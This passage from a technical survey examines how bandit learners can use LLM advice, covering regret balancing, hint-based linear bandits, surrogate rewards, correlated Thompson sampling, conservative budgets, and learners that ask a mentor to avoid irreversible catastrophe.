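To keep the two claims equal, the master lets the advised learner act 16 times for each turn of UCB1. If the LLM always names B, the advised learner averages 0.5. After about 1,580 rounds, UCB1 has acted only 93 times, just enough for the master to drop the advised learner. The upper limit from the advised learner's claim is then 0.588, below the lower limit of 0.590 from UCB1's record. The advised learner has lost about 600 by then.

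The outcome depends heavily on the claims:

| Claim of the advised learner | Claim of UCB1 | Regret over 10,000 rounds if the LLM always names A | Regret if it always names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (UCB1 alone) | | 38 | 38 |
| √n | 4√n | 17 | 630 |
| 4√n | 4√n | 32 | 260 |
| √n | √n | 32 | 140 |

With the claims in the second row, the pair beats UCB1 on average only if the LLM is right about 97% of the time. If the two claims are equal, the learners share the rounds equally, which limits both the gain and the harm. A claim of √n for UCB1 makes the test more sensitive. That claim appears to be true here, since UCB1's regret on the worst two-armed problem is about 97 over 10,000 rounds, but the usual proofs support only a much larger one.

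A smaller error by the LLM can do more harm. If B yields 0.74 instead of 0.5, the claims in the second row produce no contradiction within 10,000 rounds, so the advised learner keeps 16 of every 17 rounds. The pair then loses about 1,500, whereas UCB1 alone would lose about 70.

The theorem of Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues allows even more. If the best learner with a true claim claims d√n, total regret is at most

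(M + 2d√B) × d√T + 5dc√(BT ln(M ln T/δ)) + 2M,

where B is the number of learners with false claims. For the pair in the second row this is about 8,900, close to the 10,000 that no learner can exceed. The factor d² reflects the unequal shares, because a learner with a modest claim gets few turns while one with a boastful claim gets many.

A better bound also holds for learners that violate their claims by a wide margin. If a bad learner's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds it plays, the part of the bound that covers detecting it hardly grows with T. This happens when the LLM always names B. The extra loss of about 600 would be the same over a million rounds, because the master would drop the advised learner at the same point.

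Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their version of regret balancing on a choice between UCB and an algorithm related to LinUCB. UCB did better in the simulation where the features didn't matter, and the other algorithm did better in the one where they did. Regret balancing finished between the two both times, as one would expect, because it has to spend some rounds on the worse algorithm to find out which is better.

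Later researchers have kept the same two steps. *Causal Bandits* (2024) applies a 2021 refinement, dynamic balancing, to bandits that reveal extra information after each action, and cuts the growth of regret over T rounds from T^(3/4) to √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is a drop from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constant factors.

### What no master can avoid

Some of the extra regret from running both learners is unavoidable. Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues describe two learners, one of which has no regret at all, and prove that any master choosing between them still has regret of at least order √T/ln T. The worse learner improves over time, and its shortfall in round t shrinks like 1/(√t ln t). This difference is so small that the master has a fixed chance of favouring the wrong learner even after unlimited observations. A master therefore can't be guaranteed to preserve the logarithmic regret that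 UCB1 has when it runs alone.

This hard case could describe an LLM that is given its past results and slowly improves, but it doesn't describe A and B, where the advised learner's shortfall stays at 0.4.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove another lower bound, for a master that is given neither the best arm's reward nor the rate at which the better learner's regret grows. If that regret grows like T^x, the master's regret grows faster than T^x on some problem. To limit lost reward, the master must stop using a learner that appears to perform badly. But another learner could act identically up to that point and would have pulled the best arm from then on. The master can't distinguish the two without running the learner for more rounds and risking more lost reward. Regret balancing deals with this by requiring a claimed regret bound for each learner, and Corral by requiring the designer to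 set η.

Marinov and Zimmert prove a limit for the case where the LLM proposes a rule that maps customers to arms. They show that a learner cannot do especially well when the best rule belongs to a small set and still do nearly as well as usual when it belongs to a much larger one, which answers a question posed in *Open Problem* (2020). If the learner's regret against the LLM's rule is at most C√T, then on some problem its regret against the best rule in a set of N is at least of order (ln N/C) × √T.

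With N = 72 billion possible rules (ln N is about 25) and T = 10,000 rounds, regret without advice is of order √(T ln N), or 500, if we ignore the number of arms. A learner that limits its regret against the LLM's rule to 100 must allow regret of 2,500 against some other rule.

In Marinov and Zimmert's construction, following the LLM's rule gives no information about the alternatives, while each departure from it tests all of them at once. Finding out whether any better rule exists still takes about as many departures as finding the best one, so the learner cannot quickly check that the LLM's rule is good enough. They prove the full trade-off for learners that choose a rule before seeing the customer, as Exp4 does. For other learners, they prove only that the combination the open problem asked for is impossible.

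*Pareto Optimal Model Selection in Linear Bandits* (2021) proves a similar limit for linear bandits when the required model complexity is unknown, and gives algorithms that reach the limit.

### A hint that is nearly free

Linear bandits over a ball are an exception, because the learner can test a suggestion by trying actions that are almost the same. In this setting, the learner of Cutkosky and colleagues has regret of order √T when the hint is accurate and of order d√T at worst.

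A general-purpose master algorithm can't take advantage of a good hint and also match the ordinary learner's guarantee when the hint is bad. If Corral combined a learner that always plays the hint with an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, the typical regret bound over T rounds with d features would be √T for a good hint and d²√T for a bad one. With 20 features and 16 million rounds, those bounds are 4,000 and 1.6 million, compared with 80,000 for the ordinary algorithm alone.

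Cutkosky and colleagues start from a simpler idea. If the learner knew how much the hint loses per round, it could multiply that loss by T and compare the result with d√T. It would play the hint in every round if the result were smaller, and ignore the hint otherwise. The difficulty is estimating the loss without adding much regret.

Let θ be the list of true weights and h the hint, both as arrows from the centre of the ball. The best action points in the direction of θ. The hint's loss depends on how much of θ lies at right angles to h, and if the hint isn't terrible, it lies between 0.5 and 3 times

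(length of that part)² / (length of θ).

The learner estimates this in three phases.

1. It tries random directions until it has a rough estimate of the length of θ.
2. It compares the hint with a slightly tilted version of it. If the tilt has size Δ, a good hint loses only about Δ² per round from the tilt, while the change in reward that reveals a bad hint is proportional to Δ. In case the hint points the wrong way altogether, the learner runs the same test on its exact opposite and drops whichever is clearly worse.
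3. Once it has enough evidence that the hint is bad, it switches to an ordinary algorithm for the remaining rounds. If that evidence never comes, it stays close to the hint.

With θ of length 1 and 16 million rounds, Δ² is of order 1/√T, or about 0.00025. Even if the second phase lasts for the whole run, the tilt adds only about 4,000 to the regret when the hint is good. The learner repeats the same random tilt because a fixed tilt shifts the average reward by a small amount σ. Drawing a new tilt each time would only increase the variance of the rewards by σ², which is much harder to detect. One tilt may happen to miss the error, so the learner runs several tests in parallel and takes the median.

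Cutkosky and colleagues also consider m hints at once, such as several suggestions from an LLM. Regret against the best hint is then of order m^(2/3)√T, which is four times as large for eight hints as for one. The worst-case rate is still d√T as long as m is at most d.

### Why separate arms leave no slack

Lattimore proved that, for separate arms, the product of regret against the hint and worst-case regret can't be much below KT. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that the corresponding limit for the ball is dT. The limits are equal when K = d, but the starting points differ. The table assumes 16 million rounds and omits constants and logarithms.

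| Problem | Regret without a hint | Regret with an accurate hint | Regret with a bad hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 separate arms | 17,900 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Ball with 20 features | 80,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

A good algorithm for separate arms is already on the frontier, since 17,900² is KT, so it can lower one regret only by raising the other. In the ball, the best possible rate without a hint is d√T, whose square is d times the frontier value. A good hint can therefore reduce regret to √T without raising the worst-case rate. Reducing it below √T makes the worst case worse here too.

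The difference comes from the shape of the action set. There is no action between A and B, so a learner that follows the LLM's advice to pull A can test B only by giving up the whole difference in reward. In the ball, the learner can move slightly away from the suggested action and learn something while losing almost no reward. Headlines and customer replies are separate options like A and B, so a learner choosing among them can't explore this way. It might be able to when the advice is about a continuous mix of settings, if reward really is linear in them.

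"For free" means "no worse" only in the same-rate sense, and the constants in the proofs are very large. They allow the learner to underestimate the hint's loss by a factor of about three million, and the bound on worst-case regret would grow by the same factor. The actual estimates should be far better. The guarantee for good hints also requires the length of θ to be at least 3,734/√T, so if the length is 1, T must be at least about 14 million rounds.

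The hint also helps only if it is very good. Cutkosky and colleagues prove that a hint can't improve the rate if it loses on the order of d/√T per round, which is 0.005 with these numbers. Over 16 million rounds, even a hint this good loses as much as an algorithm that starts without one.

### Choosing among LLMs when ratings are scarce

All these masters receive a reward in every round. A service that answers questions with LLMs often receives none, because most users never rate an answer. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study how to choose among K LLMs when the learner can buy ratings, from people or a stronger LLM, for only m of T prompts.

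Their algorithm keeps a separate linear model of each LLM's quality, based on d features of the prompt, and sends each prompt to the LLM with the highest upper confidence bound. After every T/m prompts an LLM answers, the learner requests one rating for that LLM. It chooses the most informative past prompt, measured by how much it would increase the determinant of that LLM's matrix M, the same kind of matrix that LinUCB uses. Regret is at most of order dT√(K/m). If the learner can rate every LLM's answer to a chosen prompt, the factor √K disappears.

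They tested the algorithm on 60,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 had judged. The six LLMs were two versions of GPT-3.5, two of GPT-4, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all of them old by 2026. The comparison method in the table collects ratings only for the current prompt.

| Prompts with ratings | Regret, one answer rated, most informative past prompt | Regret, one answer rated, current prompt | Regret, all six answers rated, most informative past prompt |
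|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 74 |

Looking back helps when the learner can rate only one answer per prompt, but it helps less than seeing the answers the learner would otherwise have missed. Rating all six answers to 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 ratings and gives a regret of 673, compared with 2,296 for 5,000 ratings of single answers. The service would have to generate all six answers for the 1,000 prompts, which adds cost.

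The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 40 features and six LLMs, the bound for single ratings exceeds the number of rounds until the learner has collected 9,600 ratings, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

The LLMs in this study don't learn during the run, so a rarely chosen one doesn't fall behind as a rarely chosen UCB1 would. Wei and colleagues also measure regret against the best LLM for each prompt rather than an unadvised bandit, which gives no protection if all the LLMs are poor. For a guarantee relative to an unadvised bandit, the designer would have to add that bandit to the list, and starvation would be a problem again.

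Scarce ratings would also slow the test in regret balancing. In the example of A and B, the master took about 1,580 rounds to drop the advised learner. If only one round in 12 produced a rating, as with 5,000 ratings for 60,000 prompts, it would take roughly 19,000 rounds. A run of 10,000 rounds would end before then, with a loss of about 3,800 instead of 630.

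## Can advice be used so that its errors do not bias the learner?

The designs so far use the LLM's advice about which arms are good and limit the harm if it is wrong. Two other designs ignore its estimates of the arms' average rewards. One uses the LLM's predictions only to estimate whether an arm happened to get easy or hard cases. The other uses the LLM's advice about which arms are similar only to coordinate the random draws of Thompson sampling. Neither adds false rewards to the learner's records, as pseudo-observations do. However, both lose most of the benefit of an LLM that can identify the best arm.

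### Correcting for luck

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, call their algorithm MLA-UCB, for machine learning-assisted UCB. A model predicts the reward of each individual case, such as how likely a particular customer is to be satisfied with answer A. It does this for the customers who actually got A, and also for many offline cases, such as past customers who never got it. For each arm, the learner computes

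estimate = average real reward − λ × (average prediction on played cases − average prediction on offline cases).

Suppose the LLM badly underrates A and predicts 0.30 on average over the offline customers. The learner gives A to 100 customers and satisfies 86 of them. The predictions for those 100 average 0.26, so these customers were probably harder to please than usual. With λ = 1, the learner adds the difference of 0.04 to its estimate, which rises from 0.86 to 0.90. If every prediction had been 0.5 higher, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.76 and the correction would still be 0.04, because a constant error of any size cancels in the subtraction.

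Statisticians call the prediction a control variate, an observed quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and has a known mean. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Control Variates* (2021) applied control variates to bandits, but its learner needs to know the exact mean. Ji and colleagues estimate the mean from the offline cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does the same for ordinary statistics with λ fixed at 1, a value at which poor predictions can make the estimate worse. When half of all outcomes are successes, the model helps only if it is wrong less than 25% of the time.

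### How much the correction saves

MLA-UCB therefore chooses λ from the data. Let σ be the standard deviation of the real rewards, s that of the predictions, and ρ the correlation between them. With n real pulls and unlimited offline cases, the variance of the estimate for a fixed λ is

(σ² − 2λρσs + λ²s²) / n.

This variance is smallest at λ = ρσ/s, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ²/n. The predictions therefore remove a fraction ρ² of the variance, which is 9% when the correlation ρ is 0.3 and 64% when it is 0.8. At 0.8, each pull gives as much information as almost three pulls without predictions. With N offline cases instead of an unlimited number, the fraction removed is ρ²N/(n + N).

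Choosing λ also corrects errors of scale and sign. If the predictions vary twice as much as they should, λ halves. If they are consistently backwards, λ is negative and the variance falls by the same amount.

For arm B, which satisfies half of its customers, an LLM would reach a correlation of 0.3 if it could separate customers with a 65% chance of satisfaction from those with a 35% chance. A correlation of 0.8 would require groups with chances of 90% and 10%, and the LLM would have to tell them apart perfectly.

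The learner doesn't know the best λ, and estimating it from a few pulls adds noise. With n pulls and normally distributed data, this multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). The table shows the resulting change in variance from the plain average, assuming unlimited offline cases.

| Real pulls of the arm | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +100% | +82% | −28% |
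| 10 | +14% | +4% | −59% |
| 20 | +6% | −4% | −62% |
| 100 | +1% | −8% | −64% |

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the correction helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pulls. With a correlation of 0.3, the correction needs at least 14 pulls to help, so weak predictions make the estimate noisier in the early rounds, when advice should be most useful.

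Calling an LLM for every pull may also be too expensive. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Limited Control Variates* (Verma, Hanawal and Rajkumar, 2026) combines pulls that have a prediction with pulls that don't. By its formula, predictions for half of the pulls still remove 47% of the variance when the correlation between predictions and rewards is 0.8.

### The regret guarantee

MLA-UCB pulls each arm four times and then always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, computed from the corrected estimate. Ji and colleagues assume that real and predicted rewards are jointly normal, with unknown means, variances and correlation. If the number of offline cases per arm is at least of order (ln T)^(4/3), regret is at most

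2Δ ln T / ln(1 + Δ²/(σ²(1 − ρ²))), summed over the inferior arms, plus a remainder of order (ln T)^(5/6).

They also prove that no algorithm that performs decently on every problem can have a smaller leading term.

If B's rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the leading term of the regret for A and B over 10,000 rounds would be about 14.9 without predictions, 13.8 with predictions at a correlation of 0.3 and 7.2 at 0.8. The regret falls by a smaller percentage than the variance because the arms' mean rewards are far apart. When the means are close together, the regret and the variance fall by nearly the same percentage.

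With useless predictions, the leading term is the same as for the best algorithm without them. This is more precise than a matching rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the algorithm does no worse on every problem. At 10,000 rounds, (ln T)^(5/6) is about 6 and ln T is about 9, so the remainder could easily outweigh a gain of 1 from a correlation of 0.3.

The assumption of normal rewards matters in practice. Suppose two advertisements have click rates of 10% and 5%. The better one gets no clicks in its first four showings 66% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, so its index is 0 with no margin. Once the other advertisement gets a click, its index is higher and the learner doesn't return to the better one. UCB1 doesn't have this flaw, but Ji and colleagues' baseline algorithm does, because it also estimates the variance from a few pulls.

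For rewards that aren't normal, they offer a version that gives each chosen arm to a whole batch of customers. Its theorem requires a batch size of at least 8(ln T)⁴, or about 18,000 customers for 1,000 rounds, but the simulations used batches of 100. Mani and colleagues also report that, on protein data with a correlation of 0.81 and 20 labelled cases, the usual intervals for this kind of estimate contained the truth only 87% of the time, less often than those for the plain average.

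Chen and Tong (2026) extend the method to options that vary continuously in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Machine Learning Predictions*. Their regret bound grows at the standard rate, but good predictions shrink one of its factors from 1 towards √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 when the correlation ρ is 0.8. They state that the ordinary algorithm then has strictly higher regret, but their theorems compare only upper bounds on regret.

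### Experiments with surrogate rewards

In one simulation with five arms and 1,000 rounds, Ji and colleagues gave the best arm the lowest average prediction, and this error did no visible harm. Regret fell roughly in proportion to ρ², and about 1,000 offline predictions per arm were enough for the full gain. With at least 500 predictions per arm, MLA-UCB beat the baseline whenever ρ² was above 0.1.

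MLA-UCB also uses a tighter confidence bound than the baseline, so part of that gain may not come from the predictions. The batched simulations are a fairer test because both algorithms use the same margin formula, and regret fell there too.

In one test on real data, the algorithm chose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer exam questions. The predicted reward was whether a cheaper model, Llama 3.1 70B, got the same questions right. This shows whether a batch of questions was hard, but not which of the three models is best. The average ρ² was 0.15, and regret fell by a similar proportion. In a test on video recommendation, ρ² was 0.07 and the reduction was correspondingly smaller.

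### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility result

Cheung and Lyu's impossibility result for biased offline data applies to a learner that never sees both a prediction and a real reward for the same case.

MLA-UCB receives both a real reward and a prediction for every pull. Its information about how good an arm is comes entirely from the real rewards, and the predictions only remove some of the noise. The learner still has to pull arm B a number of times that grows like ln T, but each pull provides more evidence. The lower limit on regret that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 doesn't apply, because it assumes that a pull reveals only a reward.

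### Errors that do not cancel

The cancellation requires the predictions to behave the same way on offline and played cases. Suppose the provider updates the LLM after the offline run, and the new version predicts 0.1 higher for every customer. With λ = 1, every estimate is then 0.1 too low, and more offline data doesn't help. If λ is the same for all arms, their ranking doesn't change. If λ is 1 for one arm and 0 for another, the shift can reverse the order of two arms that differ by less than 0.1. The drift in GPT-3.5 Turbo's simulated choices makes this a realistic concern. The designer can avoid it by running the same model version on recent cases and repeating the offline run after every update.

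The cases in which an arm is played must also be a random sample of all cases. In a contextual bandit they aren't, because the learner chooses the arm to suit the customer. Ji and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a system that sends each query to one of several LLMs. Its learner also records predicted rewards for arms it didn't play, after subtracting an estimated constant error for each arm. This is riskier than MLA-UCB because the predictions affect how good an arm appears. The learner also estimates the error by comparing predictions with its own current model, not directly with real rewards.

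In theory, a constant error disappears and only the noise in the predictions adds regret. But in practice the errors also depended on the query, and the linear version of this learner did worse than LinUCB in five of six cases (two benchmarks with three cost settings each). A second version also runs a learner without predictions and shifts weight to whichever of the two does better. It beat LinUCB in all six cases, but its regret is guaranteed only to grow at the same rate as the better learner's.

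### Asking which arms are alike

Kakaria, Kataria and Kotawala (2026), in *Structure, Not Belief*, change only the random draws in Thompson sampling. Their learner picks several arms per round, such as five articles for a news page, and sees whether each one succeeds. The method has four steps:

1. For the first 30 rounds, the learner runs ordinary Thompson sampling.
2. It then asks an LLM once to sort the arms into eight groups, and ranks the groups by their average reward so far.
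3. It assigns every pair of arms a correlation, which is 0.7 within a group, slightly less for neighbouring groups, and about 0.1 between the best group and the worst.
4. In each later round, it draws a value for every arm with these correlations and plays the arms with the highest values.

If two arms have a correlation of 0.7, a high draw for one usually comes with a high draw for the other. Each arm's draws still have the mean and spread implied by its record of successes and failures.

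Proposition 1 guarantees that this record is exactly what ordinary Thompson sampling would have after the same plays and rewards, so the LLM can't add or remove successes. But the grouping still influences which arms the learner plays, and therefore which rewards it sees. The proposition doesn't guarantee that the learner will collect the evidence it is missing.

### What a wrong grouping can do

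Two lemmas hold even if the grouping is wrong. One shows that correlation can only raise the chance that several chosen arms all get high draws at once, which helps when the learner has to find several good arms together.

The other lemma shows that if two arms are equally uncertain and their draws have correlation r, the variance of the difference between the draws is 1 − r times what it would be if they were independent. Suppose arm A is better than arm B, but unlucky early rewards have left A's estimate at 0.3 and B's at 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With independent draws, A's draw exceeds B's about once in 13 rounds. With a correlation of 0.7, it does so about once in 200. Grouping the two arms together therefore delays the discovery that A is better.

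If all arms have the same correlation and the same uncertainty, the effect is identical to tempering, which shrinks the spread of every independent draw. A correlation of 0.7 is equivalent to cutting the spread to 55% of its original size.

Neither lemma bounds the regret. The paper's regret theorem covers a different sampler, which updates the correlations as data arrive, and it assumes that the LLM's grouping describes the true relationships. Even then the advantage is temporary, because with 50 arms and the experiments' settings, the bound depends mainly on the number of groups for at most the first 150 rounds.

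The researchers also built a safeguard that returns to independent draws when the best-looking arms fall outside the LLM's top group. In one test, they put the best arms in a group with the worst ones and ranked that group first. Regret rose by 16.5% without the safeguard and by 1.8% with it. But the safeguard also makes the learner rely less on good groupings, because an arm with a few lucky successes can look like one of the best. In a later simulation of 25,000 rounds, the learner with the safeguard had 6.6% more regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, even though the groups were sorted by true quality.

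### Structure against belief

The experiments compared the method with two ways of adding the LLM's beliefs. A warm start gave each recommended arm five pseudo-successes. "Recommendation mixing" queried the LLM for good arms every 100 rounds and gave each of those arms one more pseudo-success.

| Test | Correlated draws | Warm start | Recommendation mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arms, GPT-5.4, 2,500 rounds | −18.9% | not reported | −15.5% |
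| 200 news articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10,000 rounds | −41.1% | +1.1% | not reported |

Recommendation mixing was unreliable. On the largest synthetic problems, with 50 arms and five plays per round, it raised regret by about 19% relative to ordinary Thompson sampling.

These results don't show that the LLM's groupings were good. For the synthetic arms, the LLM saw only the learner's own averages, so it had no outside knowledge to contribute, and its groups matched the true best arms only slightly better than random groups would. Kakaria and colleagues therefore replaced the LLM with simulated groupings of known quality:

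| Sampler, synthetic arms, 2,500 rounds | Cut in regret |
|---|---|
| Random groups in random order | 13.8% |
| Groups sorted by true quality | 13.9% |
| Best arms grouped with the worst | 14.2% |
| No groups, spread of each draw cut to 60% | 27.1% |

The quality of the groups made almost no difference, and a tempered sampler, which explores less, did about twice as well without any LLM. Kakaria and colleagues conclude that the tempered sampler is the method that others should have to outperform. They suggest that real groupings may matter more for news, where articles fall into topics. But the news experiment included neither random groups nor a tempered sampler, so the 41% could come mostly from reduced exploration.

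Their abstract also states that adding beliefs never helps when the advice is equally good, but their results are less clear-cut. Recommendation mixing cut regret by 5.8% with the best simulated groupings but raised it by 10.5% with random ones. The warm start made no clear difference in the simulations, but it used only five pseudo-successes, too few to test a strong prior.

Tempering is also risky because less exploration helps mainly in short runs. The tempered sampler's advantage fell from 29% after 2,500 rounds to 1% after 25,000. Zhang and Combes (2024), in *Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits*, made the opposite change for learners that must choose between fixed bundles of arms. Ordinary Thompson sampling can have regret that grows exponentially with bundle size, and they prevented this by widening the draws. That problem may not arise when any combination of arms is allowed,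 as in the tests by Kakaria and colleagues, but it is a reason not to use the 60% setting for bundles.

### What each design gives up

Suppose an LLM correctly predicts 0.9 for every customer who gets A and 0.5 for every customer who gets B. A learner that followed these predictions would always choose A and have no regret. MLA-UCB gains nothing from them, because they are the same for every customer who gets the same option and so can't explain why some were satisfied and others weren't. It would gain more from an LLM whose predictions for A averaged 0.3 but were lower for customers who are hard to please.

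Correlated sampling can't use the correct ranking either. With only two arms, the LLM's answer can indicate whether A and B are alike, but not which is better. The answer only changes how much the learner explores, which the designer could set directly.

MLA-UCB is the more useful of the two when rewards vary widely between cases and the LLM can predict that variation. A designer can check this by measuring the correlation between predictions and rewards in a modest log of past cases, even if the log covers only old arms. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a similar rule of thumb for ordinary studies: predictions that explain half of the variation roughly halve the sample needed. To check correlated sampling, the designer can run random groups and a tempered sampler on the same problem before paying for an LLM.

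## What do the guarantees leave uncovered?

A regret guarantee limits the average total loss over a run, but not when the losses occur or who bears them. It can also fail completely if a mistake is irreversible, if the rewards don't behave as the proof assumes, or if the LLM affects how the rewards are measured.

### Early losses and losses to a few people

Suppose 100 of 10,000 customers have an unusual problem. Answer A satisfies only 10% of them, while answer B satisfies 50%. A learner that gives everyone A has a regret of 0.4 × 100 = 40, even measured against the best answer for each customer. That is less than UCB1's 46 in the usual example, even though all 100 of these customers got the worse answer.

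Timing matters too. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. Their learner has a default arm with mean μ₀, such as the company's current page, and must satisfy

expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

in every round t, where α is the allowed shortfall. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB,

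1. finds the arm with the highest UCB,
2. computes a cautious estimate of the budget after pulling that arm, using the lowest plausible mean of every arm whose mean it doesn't know,
3. pulls the arm if the estimate is at least zero, and otherwise pulls the default arm.

Suppose B is the default, with a known mean of 0.5, and α is 10%. Each pull of B adds 0.05 to the budget. A's reward might be 0, so the first pull of A uses 0.45. The learner therefore pulls B nine times before it tries A. The table shows the result over 10,000 rounds if every pull returns exactly the arm's mean and the constraint is allowed to fail with probability 1 in 10,000.

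| Allowed shortfall | Pulls of B needed to build the budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 210 | 85 |
| 10% | 490 | 190 |
| 1% | 5,560 | 2,220 |

All of this regret comes from uncertainty about A. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) compares Conservative UCB with an idealised version that can check the constraint exactly. In the example, that version would pull A from the start, because A's true mean is well above the floor.

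Building the whole budget first would be much worse. With a worst-case bound of 430 for UCB and α = 10%, the learner would have to pull B for 8,600 rounds before exploring, which would add 3,440 to its regret. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order K/(αμ₀) to the usual regret bound, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Lattimore's frontier gives the same term if the regret allowed against the default arm is αμ₀T, and Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. However, the constants in their upper bound are loose. For A and B with α = 10%, the bound is about 8,900, more than twice the regret from pulling B in every round.

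An LLM could propose the arms, because the budget check comes afterwards and maintains the floor whichever arm is proposed. If the LLM always proposed an arm C that gives no reward, the learner would pull C in about 10% of rounds and B in the rest. The learner would keep 90% of the default's reward, but it would never find A, and its regret over 10,000 rounds would be about 4,500. The check must use only real rewards. If the learner counted an LLM's predictions as observations, an inflated prediction for C could raise C's lowest plausible mean and let the learner fall below the floor.

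### What a safe default can and can't do

The method needs a default arm that is good enough to fall back on. The learner can estimate that arm's mean reward if it isn't known. Wu and colleagues prove nearly the same regret bound for this case, and the difference was small in their simulations. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) also handles an unknown mean, for arms described by features. But the default has to come from somewhere other than the LLM. If the designer used the LLM's recommendation as the default and the LLM recommended B, the learner would be guaranteed only 90% of B's reward.

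The original constraint applies to expected rewards, so an unlucky run can still fall short. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards actually received, with a default arm whose reward is known and constant. This resembles a guarantee of never falling behind the baseline at any moment, which only a copy of the baseline can meet. The paper's constraint is achievable because it allows some shortfall, and it compares the algorithm with the default arm instead of UCB1.

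The learner can also build up a budget on most customers and then use it on a few. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the expected reward in every round must reach the required share of the default's. This rule works when the learner can make small changes to the default action. With separate arms and no prior knowledge, it would never allow a first pull of A, because A might give no reward.

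Another option is a separate budget for each group of customers. For the 100 customers with the unusual problem, a default with a reward of 0.5 and an α of 10% would allow only 10 trials of another arm. This protects the group from experiments, but it leaves the learner with too little data to find a better answer for them.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A budget protects against losses of limited size. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that conservative methods generally assume a limit on the harm from any one round. If a single pull could lose 1,000 rounds' worth of reward, a learner that adds 0.05 to its budget with each pull of the default would need 20,000 such pulls before its budget covered one trial.

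Regret analysis usually assumes that the learner can also recover from any mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example where it can't. One action gives a reward of 1 in every round, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the learner does next. The learner doesn't know which action is which, so it can only guess, and over 10,000 rounds a wrong first guess loses nearly 10,000 in total reward. UCB1 would do worse than guessing because it starts by trying every arm, so it always ends up in the zero-reward state.

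A promise to do no worse than UCB1 is therefore worthless in this setting. The usual definition of regret can also hide the problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that some definitions compare the learner with the best action available in its current state. Once the learner is in the trap, every action is equally bad, so its later regret is zero.

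Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general version for agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Unless near-maximal reward is available forever, an agent with the stronger form of this guarantee must keep trying everything, so with probability 1 it is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to reach any state where it could be destroyed.

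*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when actions have lasting effects, returning to a safe default policy may not immediately rebuild the budget, because the learner may have left the conditions in which the default does well.

One response is to let the learner abstain, as Liaw and Plaut do. Their learner either applies an existing policy, which may cause unlimited harm on unfamiliar cases, or abstains for a reward of 0. They prove that if cases can be unfamiliar enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on cases close enough to familiar ones and stops acting where the evidence shows harm. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, when cases come from a fixed distribution, but the bound worsens exponentially with the number of features. If every case is very unfamiliar,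 no algorithm can do well, and the learner can only abstain.

### Asking a mentor

The other reply is to ask someone who knows which actions are safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it for the whole run. The learner never observes these chances, but it can ask a mentor which action to take.

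Even small risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 types of case, each with its own correct action, and the wrong one carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. Over a million rounds, a learner that has asked the mentor about only a few types guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.0004%, even though the mentor never fails. Plaut and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that, in general, a learner that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause catastrophe on some problem.

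A positive result is possible if the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor chose in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. The learner predicts the mentor's action and improves its predictions by asking the mentor at random times. It also checks whether the mentor has ever chosen the predicted action in a similar case, and asks for help if not. Under these assumptions, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero as the horizon grows.

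The 2025 paper extends this to environments where actions change what happens next, and to learners that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. For its guarantee to hold, the learner must ask for help often, on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times in T rounds with n features. Ignoring constants, that is about 2,200 questions in 10,000 rounds with two features and about 6,600 with ten. Plaut and colleagues also note that the learner must judge perfectly how similar two cases are, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

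Kosoy's learner keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might also take that action under every hypothesis that remains plausible. Otherwise it hands the decision to the advisor. The proof assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with some minimum probability.

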